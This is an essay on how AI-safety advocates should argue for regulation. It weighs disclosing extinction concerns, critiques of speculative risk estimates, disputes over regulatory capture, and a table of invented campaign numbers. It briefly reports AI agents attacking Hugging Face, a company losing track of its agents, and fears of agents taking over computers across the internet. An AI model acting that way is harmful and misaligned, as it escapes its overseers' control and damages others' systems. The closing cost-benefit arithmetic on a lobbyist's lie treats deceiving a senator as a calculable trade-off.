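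It is harder to say what a speaker should disclose if nobody asks, because nobody can list all their beliefs in a three-minute speech. One test is whether the listener would make a different decision after learning the speaker's main reason. A senator who likes an incident-reporting rule for its own sake probably wouldn't. A senator considering a bill that lets officials shut down data centres in an emergency might well, because the emergency the speaker has in mind affects how broad that power should be. In that case the speaker should give the reason without waiting to be asked.

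### Disbelief and its effect on policy

People who doubt the larger danger also dislike hidden reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), they report that many of the scholars and other independent critics who opposed SB 1047 thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the case for the bill depended on "unstated premises" that these critics didn't share. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have laws that don't need such premises, whereas Soares wanted supporters to state them.

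They call catastrophic loss of control a *speculative* risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that more research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle the chance of a nuclear war, which depends on things that haven't happened yet.

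Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting a number on the risk from AI. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar basis. Their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by factors of ten or more. An advocate who opens with "10 per cent" is likely to be asked where the number came from, and has no good answer.

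This doesn't show that the risk is small. The asteroid was also a speculative risk by their definition, and astronomers were right to keep watching it. The Indian Express opinion article *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* questions extinction percentages but argues that one can reject the prediction and still take precautions. An advocate can likewise describe how developers might lose control of AI and leave out the percentage unless someone asks for it.

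Events since then have given mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting safety. They imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it broke traffic laws, they wrote, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would give it more important work until it behaved. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was far from immediate, but public investigations followed, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to learn. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including the claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right aims.

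Their objection to the policies matters more for an advocate. If uncontrollable superintelligence is the main threat, it makes sense to use licences, export controls and bans on releasing model weights to keep powerful AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwar or exploitation, and want *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover. Wider access to AI helps build resilience but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They therefore doubt compromise will work on such questions.

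They do list measures that would help whichever side is right, such as transparency, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. The list includes most requests that suit a sceptical audience, but not a licence to train large models. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) explains what they oppose. Stephen Downes, a blogger who doesn't really agree with them, quotes their three complaints, which are that extraordinary measures tend to restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government.

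The first complaint applies to a power to block a model before release, but governments already have that power over medicines and aircraft, and a company that takes a risk with other people's lives restricts their freedom too. The complaint about process is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The department cited national security, not extinction, but an advocate who creates alarm without proposing a specific law may get more regulation of this kind.

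A law based on the extinction argument can also be too narrow, just as a child-safety law can. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but say such rules do far too little about present harms such as surveillance, data collection and the market power of technology firms.

### Fatalism, publicity and the race with China

A percentage can also make disaster sound like a matter of chance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects to people who treat building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds depend on what developers and governments do. Listeners who hear only the odds may decide that they can't do anything. There is little evidence that this is common, and Roniger's frightening article increased support for regulation. Describing the proposed rule straight after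 the danger is an easy way to guard against this reaction.

A warning that AI could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Evan Hubinger's warning came shortly before Anthropic's share sale, which Axios reported could value the company at $2 trillion. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the sale became the biggest initial public offering in history. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but this doesn't show that they attracted any.

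Advocates can avoid giving AI companies most of the free publicity by describing failures instead of powers. For example, "the company lost track of its own agents for a week" doesn't promote the product the way "this technology will be like a god" does.

A government that believes AI will be enormously powerful may also want to build it first. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI gets out of control, when an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if that began to happen. According to Soares, Vance didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese influence. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei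 opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

But politicians bring up China whether or not anyone mentions extinction. Cruz cited China to argue against AI regulation in general. An advocate who talks only about present harms can reply that the proposed rule won't slow companies down much. An advocate who talks about loss of control can also reply that a system its makers can't control is dangerous to the country that built it, so winning the race might not help. Soares took Vance's answer as a good sign because he thought Vance was engaging with the real problem instead of treating AI as just another industry. Talking about danger doesn't rule out cooperation either. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

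### The dispute over Amodei's proposal

People responded to Amodei's own plan mainly with suspicion of his motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI progress be slowed so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

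The plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

That weekend, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

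*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major American airlines in 40 years. Critics of Amodei also use the phrase for rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had therefore done some of what Sacks asked for without waiting for a law, but Sacks still called the proposal regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his objection that big labs could absorb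 the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. But legislators can exempt start-ups, as California's SB 53 does from its main duties. Sacks himself wrote in October that some ideas in an Anthropic-drafted bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

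David Sacks objected that the draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), and a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Congress could address this objection by raising the threshold, but a higher one would be open to Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models may be just as dangerous.

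Townhall also fairly criticized the September essay for saying nothing about product liability. Liability costs a company more when its product does more damage, while audits cost about the same regardless. Amodei addressed this in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would presumably have asked for the opposite, although accepting liability that already exists is a small concession.

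The evaluators' independence is a more awkward subject. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, gets some funding from an organization whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These connections don't show that METR has been lenient with any company, but a legislator could avoid the problem by having a public agency choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

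Sacks also told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a leading AI company if he thought the technology would end humanity, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. Amodei answers that careful companies can make the risk very small and push competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Albergotti thinks the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, also accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried, but thinks that by building AI anyway they make it acceptable for everyone else to build it.

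Even if they were, their proposal might still be a good one. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, but there are still burglars. Not everyone thought Anthropic was asking for too much power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control and thinks slowing down isn't enough.

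Advocates outside the companies don't have to defend Amodei, but they attract some of the same suspicion. Townhall points out that the first three accounts to spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post belonged to people whose groups get money through a fund that directs an Anthropic investor's donations. Opening with children instead of extinction won't prevent that suspicion, and could make it worse if the listener learns about the funding later. An advocate should say who pays for the work before anyone asks, and support at least one provision that AI companies dislike.

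### A comparison with invented numbers

An advocate choosing between campaigns can roughly estimate what each would achieve by multiplying the chance that its law passes by the share of the serious risk the law would cover. Here "serious risk" means loss of control and similar catastrophes. The numbers below are invented.

| Campaign | Chance of adoption | Share of serious risk covered | Product |
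|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow child-safety law | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Testing mandate argued from extinction | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Weaker testing mandate argued on both grounds | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 |

On these numbers the weaker mandate is the best choice, even though the child-safety law is much more likely to pass. The child-safety law would come last even if it were certain to pass, because its product would rise only to 0.05.

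Fairly small changes alter the rest of the order. The mandate argued from extinction takes the lead if its chance of adoption rises above about 0.26, for example after another incident like the one at Hugging Face. It also overtakes the weaker mandate if late amendments cut the weaker one's coverage from 0.30 to below 0.17, which is a realistic worry because California's SB 53 lost its audits through late amendments. If mentioning extinction at all puts off enough legislators to lower the weaker mandate's chance of adoption below 0.20, arguing on both grounds is no longer better than arguing from extinction alone.

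The result depends even more on which harms count. Suppose the child-safety law would prevent half of AI's present harms and the weaker mandate a tenth. For someone who cares only about those harms, the child-safety law scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the mandate 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Someone who cares about both kinds of harm would have to give the larger danger about 78 per cent of the weight before the mandate scored higher. Two advocates who agree on every number in the table can therefore choose different campaigns because they weigh the harms differently.

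The table also ignores how passing one law affects the chance of passing the next. Suppose an advocate campaigns for the child-safety law this year and the weaker mandate next year. If the laws don't affect each other, the two products add up to 0.135. If passing the child-safety law gives legislators experience with AI and raises the mandate's chance to 0.45, the total becomes 0.153. If passing it makes legislators feel they have dealt with AI and lowers the mandate's chance to 0.25, the total is 0.117. Nobody has measured which effect is more likely.

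Narayanan and Kapoor would probably distrust the coverage figures, which depend on the kind of guess about catastrophe that they reject. They would also point out that a law can do harm. If a licensing rule concentrated power in two companies, some of its effects would belong in the table as negative numbers.

The table also leaves out trust. Suppose the lobbyist's lie raises the weaker mandate's chance from 0.35 to 0.45, a gain of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If exposure would halve the chance of one similar law later, the loss would be 0.175 × 0.3 = 0.0525, so by this arithmetic the lie has a net benefit unless the risk of exposure is above 57 per cent. If exposure would halve the chances of three such laws, including ones that other advocates are working on, that threshold falls to 19 per cent. The lie also wrongs the senator even if nobody finds out, which the table doesn't count either.
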